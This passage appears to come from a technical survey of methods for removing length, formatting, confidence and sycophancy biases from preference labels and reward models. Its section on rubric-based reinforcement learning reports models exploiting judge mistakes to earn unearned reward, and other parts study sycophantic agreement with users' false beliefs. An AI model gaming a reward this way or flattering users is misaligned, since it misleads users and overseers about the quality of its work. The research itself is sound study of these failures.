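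The opposed pair reaches that strength only when the two responses are close in quality. If the better response leads by 3 points on quality and the worse one gains 2 from a compliment, the model already scores the better one 1 point higher, and the push falls to 0.27. Training can also widen that lead by giving quality more weight, without changing the compliment's weight. This can't happen with a tie, because the score gap closes only when the compliment stops adding to the score.

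As with the flipped pairs, too many opposed pairs can teach the model the opposite bias. Ties stop changing the weight on compliments once it reaches zero, so they are safer when the developer doesn't know how strong the bias is. Opposed pairs are more efficient if the developer knows the bias's strength and can measure the property.

A developer can build opposed pairs only for properties they have identified. Ties reduce the weight on any spurious feature that differs between the responses, so a varied collection could, in theory, weaken biases that nobody has noticed. But in the language-model experiments, the researchers knew which features were spurious and made the ties differ in them. The neutral pairs described earlier, built from unrelated prompts, also vary many features without anyone listing them, but *Selective Tie Learning* notes that the theory doesn't cover these pairs, because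 two off-topic responses usually differ in content as well as style. To test whether ties weaken unnoticed biases, researchers would need to collect ties without looking for any particular property, then measure a property they hadn't used to choose them.

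## Labelling quality and the undesired property separately

Ties and balanced pairs both depend on someone judging quality correctly. Developers can try to improve that judgement by asking about quality and the undesired property separately, rather than asking which response is better overall. They then decide how much each answer should count.

### Separate ratings

BeaverTails, a safety dataset that researchers at Peking University published in 2023, has separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons for each pair of responses. A clear answer to a dangerous request can be the more helpful response but also the more harmful one, which a single label would hide. PKU-SafeRLHF, from the same group, kept both comparisons and added ratings of harm severity. For HelpSteer, also from 2023, annotators scored individual responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.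 A high verbosity score doesn't imply that a response is good, so a developer can give verbosity zero or negative weight when combining the scores for training.

Separate ratings may weaken a preference for formatting. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and the average decided which response was preferred. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared these labels with GPT-4's overall preferences on the AlpacaEval benchmark. In AlpacaEval, 61.7% of preferred responses and 50.0% of the others contained lists, a gap of 11.8 percentage points. In UltraFeedback, the gap was 6.6 points. Separate ratings may not explain the whole difference, because the responses also came from different models. In addition, people who gave a single overall vote on Chatbot Arena produced a gap of 7.2 points, close to UltraFeedback's.

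More detailed instructions can make labels less useful. He et al. had an LLM judge label responses under six sets of instructions, then trained a model on each set of labels with DPO. A short prompt that asked for one score per response gave the best average result, 43.5. Pairwise comparison with general guidelines and explanations gave 41.2, and guidelines written for each task lowered this to 40.3. The drop from 41.2 to 40.3 came entirely from the three benchmarks on which an LLM judge assesses overall quality, while scores rose slightly on the two with checkable answers. The task-specific guidelines may therefore have moved the labels away from what LLM judges score highly for overall quality, without making the answers less correct. This can't fully explain the short prompt's advantage, because it did best on all five benchmarks.

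### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric divides the judgement further by listing criteria for a particular prompt. For the knuckle question, it might require that the answer deny the link with arthritis, explain the popping sound and avoid congratulating the user on a reduced risk. An LLM judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

reward = Σ w_j · c_j / Σ w_j

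Here c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. With weights of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.9, a correction that omits the explanation but meets the other two criteria scores 1.9/2.2, or 0.86.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science prompt, based on a reference answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, using these criteria as the reward. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, their best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's direct ratings from 1 to 10.

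Much of the benefit seems to come from the reference answer. In a smaller comparison, having a reference answer in view when giving direct ratings raised the HealthBench score from 23.9% to 31.7%, and writing rubrics with one raised it from 32.0% to 35.9%. In the best version, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single score, rather than separate verdicts that were then added up. These results may overstate the method's benefit, because HealthBench is itself based on rubrics and GPT-4o-mini served as judge in both training and testing. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that is less exposed to this problem, the relative gain was 7%.

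*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) isolates the effect of the list more clearly. The researchers showed a language model responses of varying quality and had it list the ways they could fail, as yes-or-no requirements. A judge scored responses on each requirement, assisted by a program when code could check it, and the weighted averages determined the DPO pairs. The trained model met 84.1% of the requirements on an instruction-following benchmark, up from 78.1%. When the same judge labelled the pairs without a checklist, the figure was 76.1%. Of the methods compared, only checklists improved results on all five benchmarks, although a standard reward model did better on AlpacaEval.

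In early runs, the trained models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without unnecessary information.

### How models exploit a rubric

A model can earn rubric points it doesn't deserve if the judge makes mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by having three stronger judges recheck the criteria that the training judge had newly credited at each stage of training. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a more accurate training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical mistakes were accepting half of a two-part requirement, crediting a statement that the response only implied,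 and accepting a response that was on the right topic but didn't meet the criterion.

A better judge can't correct a rubric that omits something important. After the model was trained with the more accurate judge, the three stronger judges preferred its medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. LLM judges more often err by favouring longer answers, so length bias is unlikely to explain why they preferred the original model's shorter ones.

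The rubrics' content probably explains this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% depended on checking that a claim was true or that something undesirable was absent. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a rubric can list the facts an answer needs but can't realistically list every way an answer might be bloated, overconfident or misleading. Their evidence is correlational, since they did not train on rubrics with more negative criteria.

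One remedy is to leave out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut is rewarded every time. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested leaving out 30% and 50% of the criteria, scoring all responses to a prompt on the same remaining ones. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on science questions, the average score that a stronger judge gave late in training was 57.4% with half the criteria left out, compared with 50.4% under the full rubric. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric, so exploitation continued, but more slowly. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training starts.

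### Why separate questions don't guarantee separate answers

Asking about accuracy doesn't ensure that the answer reflects only accuracy. Suppose that

accuracy rating = true accuracy + κ · confidence

where κ measures how far a confident tone raises the rating. Training on this rating rewards confidence with weight κ. A developer who also collects a confidence rating and gives it zero weight has not removed κ, because it is already part of the accuracy rating.

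In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found such spillover in crowdworkers' ratings. Some of the responses the crowdworkers rated had been written for a different prompt. These deserved low marks for relevance but not for factual accuracy, which crowdworkers were instructed to judge regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people first form a general impression of a response and let it influence every rating.

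In a second experiment, hidden instructions made models write in either an authoritative or a cautious tone. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of responses. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially when the tone was assertive. The cautious tone led them to report more factual errors than in ordinary responses, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. Because the researchers did this checking themselves, their labels are only an estimate of the true error rates.

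*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that participants relied too heavily on strongly worded answers in every language tested. This supports the 2023 result but does not replicate it, because the tasks differ and a person deciding whether to rely on an answer may check it less carefully than a paid annotator looking for errors.

LLM judges have a similar weakness. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), LLMs gave confident interview answers an average score of 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61. Three methods of reducing this bias narrowed the gap for some models, but other models stayed biased or became more so. LLM judges may be more biased against hedging than people are, since *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLMs penalised expressions of uncertainty and humans did not. Developers can test their own judges with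 EMBER, a benchmark from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) that covers single ratings and pairwise comparisons.

The rating on one criterion in a rubric also affects the ratings on others. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that LLM judges tend to give similar scores on all criteria even when a response is clearly weaker on some. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared judging criteria one at a time with judging them together. When a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged medical conversations both ways, 88.7% of verdicts matched, but every verdict matched in only 36% of conversations. Random variation doesn't explain the differences, because repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time.

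*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judged each criterion in a separate call in its main runs, which prevents the other criteria from influencing a verdict. This takes more computation, and the judge still reads the whole response each time, so a confident tone can affect every verdict. Training a judge to give the same verdicts whether it judges the criteria together or separately makes it more consistent, but preserves any bias in the separate verdicts.

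### Who labels and what they can see

Shapira and colleagues' untested conjecture is that labels favour agreement less when someone other than the prompt's author supplies them. The benefit should depend on how common the user's misconception is. Suppose labellers who share the misconception, including the user, choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and other labellers choose it 30% of the time. Independent labellers would then choose it 45% of the time if three in ten of them share the misconception, but 65% of the time if seven in ten do. Independent labellers could also choose the agreeing answer because it seems kinder.

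Existing datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as in who labelled them, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of who does the labelling. A direct test would have the prompt's author and a stranger label the same pairs of responses.

A developer can also hide the user's opinion from the labeller. If a user says they gave up knuckle cracking to avoid arthritis, the labeller would see only the question "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" The labeller then has less reason to favour an answer because it pleases the user. But a response that begins "You were right to stop" reveals the opinion, and a labeller who believes the myth will still choose the wrong answer. This approach also doesn't work when the response has to judge the opinion itself, as when a user asks for criticism of their argument.

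Irrelevant details can influence LLMs. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), LLM annotations shifted by 12 to 13 percentage points when a sentence said that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed the business model. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could inspect the evidence itself and confirmed that a database migration had moved all 200 rows. After a false warning attributed to an expert, it scored the work 0.70 instead of 0.99. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. These models were answering users, so the effect on a judge may differ.

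Giving LLM judges extra information can improve their judgements. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small judges given an exam's marking scheme gave the same scores as the most expensive judges and showed no length bias. Without the scheme, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. Nearly all of the scheme's benefit came from the official answer, so the result may not extend to advice or other questions with many acceptable answers. Reference answers can also mislead judges. In *Curse of Knowledge*, they raised three judges' accuracy by 2.7 to 4.7 points on ordinary items but lowered it on items designed to exploit the judges' biases.

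Choosing a stronger judge helps with some biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that meaningless padding had much less effect on stronger judges, with a measure of verbosity bias falling from 0.547 to about 0.13. A majority vote among several judges helped less than expected because their errors overlapped. A generally capable judge may still favour sycophantic answers, as the three LLM judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested did in most pairs.

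Experts can check a sample of the labels and use the results to correct the rest. If they find that crowdworkers overrate the accuracy of assertive answers by 0.5 points and of cautious answers by 0.1, the developer can subtract the difference, 0.4, from the ratings of assertive answers. This assumes that the error is about the same on questions the experts didn't check. But expert checks can't recover a stable preference where annotators don't have one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in one dataset received ratings from one end of the scale to the other.

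For sycophancy, a grader can first check whether the user's claim is valid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an LLM assign each claim one of seven labels, such as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. The LLM then rated the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A response counts as inappropriate agreement only if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. The grader matched human majority labels on 92% of 299 examples and expert labels on 93% of another 99. But if the grader wrongly treats the knuckle myth as true, it will label the claim valid and won't flag a response that agrees with it.

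### Adjusting for length and style after labelling

A developer can also estimate how much length influenced the labels and remove that influence afterwards. AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, introduced such an adjustment in 2024. The length-adjusted win rates given earlier for Liu and colleagues' cross-prompt pairs use it. In simplified form, the adjustment fits

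log-odds(model's answer wins) = θ + γ · d

where d is the difference in length, γ is the effect of length on the judge's choice, and θ is the model's advantage when the answers are equally long. The adjusted win rate is σ(θ), the prediction for d = 0. AlpacaEval's full version also includes a term for the difficulty of each prompt and limits the effect of very large length differences.

Suppose a model's answer is longer than the baseline's on 800 prompts and wins 65% of those comparisons. On another 200 prompts it is shorter and wins 50%. The raw win rate is 62%. If d is +1 for longer answers and −1 for shorter ones, then in log-odds θ + γ = 0.62 and θ − γ = 0, so θ and γ both equal 0.31. The adjusted win rate is σ(0.31), or about 58%.

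Style control on Chatbot Arena extends this approach to a ranking of many language models. It fits a Bradley–Terry model with one strength for each language model and terms for differences in length, headings, bold text and lists. The ranking uses only the strengths.

This adjustment is wrong when length reflects content. If the longer answers in the example won because they gave reasons, then 62% was the right figure. The regression has no term for reasons, so it attributes their effect to length and subtracts about four points that reflect real quality. Adding a measure of content, such as the number of correct and relevant claims, could fix this, but only if the developer can measure content independently of length. The regression also doesn't correct for properties it has no term for, so a model that wins through flattery keeps its advantage.

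AlpacaEval's developers reported that the adjustment raised the correlation between its rankings and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. This is only limited evidence that the adjustment isolates quality, because Arena voters also favour longer responses. In the votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, preferred responses averaged 192 words and the others 160.

The same calculation can correct training labels. If 70% of annotators chose the longer response in a pair, the log-odds are 0.85. Subtracting the estimated length effect of 0.31 leaves 0.54, which corresponds to a 63% preference, and the developer would train on that instead. If the longer response won because of its content, training on the corrected label teaches the model to undervalue that content.

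### How few biased labels are enough

A small number of one-sided labels can give a reward model a strong preference for formatting. Zhang and colleagues removed all examples with bold text or lists from a set of UltraFeedback pairs. They added a few pairs in which the preferred response was the same as the rejected one except that it had this formatting. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs that differed only in formatting. An unbiased model should prefer the formatted version about 50% of the time.

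| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The UltraFeedback set had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. These added pairs probably had such a large effect because formatting was the only difference within each one, and no other pair in the data trained the model to ignore formatting. In an ordinary dataset, where formatted responses sometimes lose, the same number of biased pairs might have a smaller effect.

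Policies trained on these rewards used more bold text and lists. The effect was stronger in online training, where the reward model keeps scoring the policy's new responses, than in training where the developer collected and scored all the responses in advance.

On the original UltraFeedback pairs, deleting every pair that contains the formatting reduced the reward model's preference for bold text from 89.0% to 49.0% and for lists from 92.5% to 52.5%. But it also removed 57% of the data, and accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Checking only averages won't reliably reveal the problem, because adding 0.7% of one-sided pairs changes the average difference in list use between preferred and rejected responses by only about 0.7 percentage points.

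## Reward models that score quality apart from the undesired property

Deleting biased pairs removes information about quality along with the bias. A developer can instead keep all the pairs and change how the reward model scores a response. The simplest methods correct a trained reward model for one specified property. More ambitious designs train the model to split its representation of a response into one part for quality and another for everything else.

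### Subtracting what length predicts

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat a reward model's score as a sum:

score = calibrated reward + bias(length)

To estimate the bias, they score a large batch of responses and work out the typical score at each length. They use local regression, which fits a separate line around each length and gives nearby responses the most weight. The correction then subtracts the difference between the typical scores, written r̂:

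corrected difference = r(A) − r(B) − (r̂(length of A) − r̂(length of B))

Suppose a 300-word answer scores 4.0 and a 100-word answer to the same prompt scores 3.4. If 300-word responses typically score 3.5 and 100-word responses 2.5, the long answer is 0.5 above the typical score for its length and the short one is 0.9 above, so the short answer ranks higher by 0.4. The method needs no new labels or training, and calibrating 300,000 responses took 30 seconds on one processor.

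Calibration assumes that, for any two response lengths, the expected difference in true quality is zero. If that is false, calibration removes some real quality from the score, as adjusting labels for length can. The regression also pools all prompts. Fein and colleagues, who re-tested the method under best-of-N, point out that such a correction may not hold within a single prompt.

Across 33 public reward models, calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty per character reduced it only to 0.21, partly because reward models use different scales, so one penalty can't suit them all. Applying the fixed penalty first and then calibrating produced the largest average gain in accuracy on RewardBench, 3.1 points.

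Huang and colleagues also used calibrated scores to choose pairs for DPO. Compared with the original scores, these raised the length-adjusted win rate by about 9.5 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 7 points for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Some of this gain is expected, because the calibration and the adjusted win rate both treat the average effect of length as bias. But the adjustment can't explain why the models also lost less accuracy on eight other benchmarks than they did with the original scores.

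### Removing a direction from the activations

Regression requires a number for the property, which is easy to get for length but harder for hedging. Fein and colleagues instead look for the property in the reward model's activations, the values the network computes internally. A reward model usually ends in a linear layer, so its score is w · h, where h is the final vector of activations and w is a vector of weights. They collect responses with and without the property and calculate the direction that separates the two groups:

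p = (average h with the property − average h without it), scaled to length 1

They then subtract the part of each response's activations that lies along this direction:

h_new = h − α · (p · h) · p

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component of h along p. Because the last layer is linear, the score falls by α · (w · p) · (p · h). The size of the correction therefore depends on w · p, which measures how strongly the reward model rewarded that direction. If the model penalised the property, w · p is negative and the correction raises the score.

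Suppose the activations have two components, accuracy and length, with weights w = (2, 1). A short correct answer with h = (1, 0) scores 2, and a long wrong answer with h = (0, 3) scores 3. If the example responses differ only in length, p = (0, 1). Removing this direction leaves the correct answer's score at 2 and lowers the wrong answer's score to 0.

If the longer examples were also more accurate, the direction might instead be p = (0.6, 0.8). Removing it changes the effective weights from (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), so accuracy raises the score less and length lowers it. A long correct answer with h = (1, 3) then scores −1, while a short wrong answer with h = (0, 0) scores 0.

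The examples therefore have to differ as little as possible in anything but the undesired property. For length, Fein and colleagues used correct answers to school mathematics problems and wordier versions of them. For hedging, they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to an answer and changed nothing else.

Removing either direction worked fairly well on other prompts. Removing the length direction reduced the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07 in the oldest of the five reward models, and lowered average accuracy across the five from 70.1% to 69.3%. Removing the hedging direction did not change average accuracy. Without it, the models still scored direct answers higher on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, but scored hedged answers higher where they ranked them wrongly.

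Explicit confidence labels, such as "confidence: high", were harder to correct. A model's preferred confidence should correlate strongly with correctness. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Setting α to 0.5 left the second model's correlation almost unchanged. Its preference for confidence probably contained information about which answers were right.

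Agreement with the user is harder still, although an earlier study reported some success. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear classifier, or probe, to recognise sycophantic responses from a reward model's activations. They subtracted the probe's output S from the reward R:

new reward = R − λ · S

They chose λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward did across responses to the same prompt. In the test, a language model gave feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to really like or really dislike. As best-of-N chose from more responses, up to 32, the feedback selected with the original reward followed the user's opinion more closely, while the feedback selected with the new reward followed it less.

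This test measures only how positive the feedback is, not whether it became more accurate or whether the penalty also discourages warranted agreement. Fein and colleagues examined that trade-off using questions with known answers. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right. Removing an agreement direction couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with correct users or causing other losses. A fixed penalty on agreement would likewise help on the knuckle question but hurt on the smoking one.

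### Two output heads

A developer who is training a new reward model can build the separation into it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two linear output layers, or heads, that use the same activations. One head produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. Training fits their sum r = r_Q + r_L to the preference pairs and adds two terms to the loss:

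loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + λ_L · (|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)) + λ_O · |w_Q · w_L|

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of responses, and w_Q and w_L are the weights of the two heads. The first added term pushes the correlation with length towards zero for the quality score and towards one for the length score. The second pushes the two weight vectors to be perpendicular, so that the heads use different directions in the activations. After training, the developer discards the length head and optimises the policy on r_Q alone.

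The length head helps during training because it can account for labels that favour longer responses, which the quality head would otherwise have to fit by itself. Chen and colleagues compared policies at the same average response length. They found that policies trained on r_Q received better evaluation scores than those trained on an ordinary reward, even when they tuned the ordinary training extensively and added length penalties. The result held for two reinforcement-learning algorithms.

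A score can have zero correlation with length and still depend on it. If responses of 100, 200 and 300 words score 1, 0 and 1, the correlation is zero, but length completely determines the score, and a policy could still gain by padding a 200-word answer. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, and add that removing the correlation is sometimes wrong because a prompt may ask for a particular length.

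### Comparing one response under two prompts

The alternative that Cai and colleagues propose is to teach the reward model when length matters. They create two new comparisons from each preference pair, each using a single response with two versions of the prompt:

- They add a length limit that the chosen response breaks. The response should score higher under the original prompt.
- They add a length limit that the rejected response meets. The response should score higher under the new prompt.

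If x is the original prompt and x₁ and x₂ are the two new versions, the added loss is

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x₁, chosen)) − λ · log σ(r(x₂, rejected) − r(x, rejected))

A word count determines these labels, so no one has to judge quality. Both kinds of comparison are necessary because a model trained only on the first could learn that any length limit lowers the score, and a model trained only on the second could learn that any limit raises it.

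To test for length bias, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers so that the better one was sometimes longer and sometimes shorter. The reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked the better answer 72.4% of the time, compared with 60.9% for ODIN and 55.6% for ordinary training. Responses from a DPO version of the method beat the starting model's 64.3% of the time, compared with 42.5% for ordinary DPO, and were about 17% shorter.

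Why this works is unclear, because the new comparisons don't directly penalise a preference for length. If a reward model adds a fixed bonus for every word, the bonus is the same under both prompts and cancels out. Cai and colleagues suggest that explicitly learning to recognise length reduces the implicit bias. Another possibility is that the new comparisons make the model rely more on the prompt. In Cai and colleagues' earlier tests, ordinary reward models picked the chosen response about 60% of the time even when the prompt was just the words "empty prompt", almost the same as with the real prompts.

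### Splitting the representation without naming a property

Three methods from 2026 try to separate quality from undesired properties that the developer hasn't listed. They differ mainly in what they use to recognise quality.

CausalRM, from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divides a response's activations into two parts. One part, z_c, is meant to contain what causes people to prefer a response, and the other, z_n, everything else. The reward depends only on z_c. The training loss has five terms:

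loss = L_pref + λ₁ · KL(z_c) + λ₂ · KL(z_n) + λ₃ · L_rec − λ₄ · L_adv

L_pref is the usual preference loss. The two KL terms penalise each part for carrying information, and L_rec penalises the model if the original activations can't be reconstructed from both parts together. L_adv is the error of a second predictor, the adversary, that predicts the preferred response from z_n. The adversary learns to reduce this error while the rest of the model learns to increase it, which removes from z_n anything that predicts preferences.

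An undesired property can also predict preferences, and the loss does not distinguish properties that cause a preference from those that only correlate with it. If longer responses usually win, the adversary pushes information about length out of z_n, and the reconstruction term then encourages the model to store it in z_c, where it can affect the reward. The penalty on information in z_c works against this, but it applies equally to information about quality.

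CausalRM nevertheless did better in tests than one would expect from this argument. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, that response was therefore the chosen one about 94% of the time. They then tested the reward models on pairs in which the phrase carried no information. Accuracy was 70.6% for CausalRM, 66.7% for a version of ODIN that treated the phrase as its named property, and 59.2% for an ordinary reward model.

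The information penalties seem to matter most. Removing both penalties lowered CausalRM's accuracy to 46.0%, while removing the adversary lowered it only to 67.3%. The researchers describe this as a test of sycophancy, but the test uses a stock opening phrase, which is much easier to ignore than agreement with a false belief. On mathematics, CausalRM's scores also varied less with length than ODIN's, and a policy trained on them answered 74.0% of test questions correctly, compared with 67.8% for one trained on an ordinary reward.

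Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, rely on sparsity, the assumption that a small number of factors explain most preferences. Their model, BNRM, calculates the reward as

r(x, y) = Σ θ_k · Φ_k

where θ_k measures how strongly the response shows factor k and Φ_k is that factor's weight across all responses. Neither can be negative, and the model starts from a prior that favours values close to zero. A factor that helps to explain only a few preferences should therefore end up with almost no weight. Length, however, may help to explain many preferences, and sparsity gives no reason to remove a factor like that.

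The researchers tested BNRM on a set of difficult pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between BNRM's scores and response length was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary reward model. But the published averages imply that BNRM chose the better response in only about 36% of these pairs, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Random choice would give 50%, so BNRM still usually preferred the worse response.

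In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the prompt as a source of information about quality. Their method, CARP, assumes that an answer's representation is the sum of a part determined by the prompt's intent and a part determined by style, and that style is independent of the prompt. If several models answer the same prompt, their answers should share the intent part, while differences in style average out.

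CARP trains a linear decoder to predict a representation of the prompt from each of four answers to it. The squared error s shows how poorly an answer reflects its prompt, and CARP uses it to adjust the preference loss:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k · (s(chosen) − s(rejected)))

If the reward model minimises this loss, its score equals the ordinary reward minus k · s. The method therefore amounts to penalising answers that drift from the prompt.

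The decoder's error was lower for the original answer than for a longer or more sycophantic rewrite in 87.7% of pairs. But it was lower for the chosen answer than for the rejected one only 48.7% of the time. The error therefore helps detect padding and irrelevant flattery, but training still needs preference labels to determine which of two relevant answers is better.

CARP raised the overall RewardBench accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model from 83.2% to 86.8%, slightly above the 85.9% for cross-prompt pairing. Cross-prompt pairing did better with the 2-billion-parameter version. CARP lowered accuracy on safety questions for both sizes, because a good refusal may reflect a harmful prompt less closely than a compliant answer does. Lu and colleagues had already tried to limit this by switching off the adjustment for the roughly 7% of training pairs in which the chosen answer had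 a much higher error.

CARP assumes that undesired properties are independent of the prompt, but agreement with the user depends on what the prompt says. An answer that repeats the user's belief about knuckles and arthritis may let the decoder reconstruct the prompt at least as well as a correction does. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their score can favour on-topic but factually wrong answers.

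### Why preference labels can't identify quality alone

A preference label depends on a response's total reward, which can be divided in many ways. Suppose a reward model calculates r = q + b, where q is meant to measure quality and b the influence of length. Adding any function of length to q and subtracting it from b leaves r unchanged, so both versions fit every label equally well. Statisticians call this an identification problem because even unlimited data of the same kind couldn't show which version is right.

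Each method needs something besides the labels to choose between these versions. Calibration assumes that quality has no average relationship with length, and ODIN chooses a quality score that has no linear correlation with length. Both give the wrong answer if longer responses in the data really are better.

The problem is worse when the properties themselves are unknown. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) examines models meant to recover the independent factors behind unlabelled data. It proves that for any set of two or more such factors, infinitely many other sets mix all the original factors together but produce exactly the same distribution of data.

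For example, suppose accuracy a and length l are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The mixtures (a + l)/√2 and (a − l)/√2 are also independent and have the same distributions, so observing more responses can't reveal whether a model has found the original factors or the mixtures. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, and found that random seeds and training settings often affected the separation more than the choice of method did.

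Their theorem shows that separation requires assumptions about the model and the data, not that it is impossible. It doesn't directly cover reward models, because they learn from labels. The labels provide information about the total reward, but they don't identify which of its components a developer would call quality. BNRM's factors are sparse and non-negative, which rules out many mixtures and may help to recover meaningful factors. Even then, the labels alone don't establish whether a factor that often predicts the winner is accuracy or length.

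Preference labels can also fail to identify the total reward. Suppose that in every training pair, the difference in length is exactly twice the difference in quality. Weights on quality and length of (2, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) then all give the same score difference for any given training pair. On a new pair in which the better response leads by 1 on quality but is 2 units shorter, they give differences of 2, 0 and −2. The labels can't determine which weights are right because quality and length differ in the same ratio in every training pair.

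Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the condition that prevents this "overlap", which requires the data to include the combinations of traits on which the reward model will have to generalise. Their experiment, described earlier, shows that a strong correlation can do harm even when some overlap remains. It doesn't prove that learning is impossible without overlap, since the two traits still varied separately to some extent. They recommend targeted interventions, in which researchers deliberately change one trait instead of relying on the variation already in the data.

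An intervention can also help solve the first problem if someone can establish that quality did not change. Fein and colleagues could establish this for length because both versions of a mathematics answer were correct. For advice, a person or an LLM judge has to decide whether a warmer version is equally good, so the judge's biases can enter the reward, as they can with ties.

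## Penalties and constraints during optimisation

A developer can also leave the reward model as it is and discourage the undesired property while training the policy. The simplest way is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward:

maximise E[r(x, y) − α · g(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here g measures the property and α is the penalty per unit. If g counts tokens and α is 0.01, another 100 tokens add one point to the penalty. A 100-token paragraph of reasons that raises the score by two points is still worth writing, but padding of the same length that raises it by half a point isn't.

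Choosing the size of the penalty is difficult because strong optimisation magnifies small errors in it. In the earlier example, agreeing responses score 0.5 higher than the rest, and training at β = 0.25 raises agreement with the user's error from 20% to 65%. A penalty of 0.25 on agreement would limit it to 40%, and a penalty of 1 would reduce it to 3%.

### A length penalty inside DPO

DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a penalty. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore added the penalty to the objective from which DPO is derived. Solving for the reward as before gives an extra term, α times the length |y|, and the loss becomes

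loss = −E[ log σ( β log(π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)) − β log(π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)) + α · (|chosen| − |rejected|) ) ]

The new term changes the weight each pair has in training. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With α = 0.01, the weight falls to 0.27 if the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one and rises to 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. In effect, the term accounts for part of a longer response's win, so the policy needs to change less to fit the preference. If labellers favour length by more than α per token, some of the bias remains, and if they favour it by less, the policy learns to write responses that are too short.

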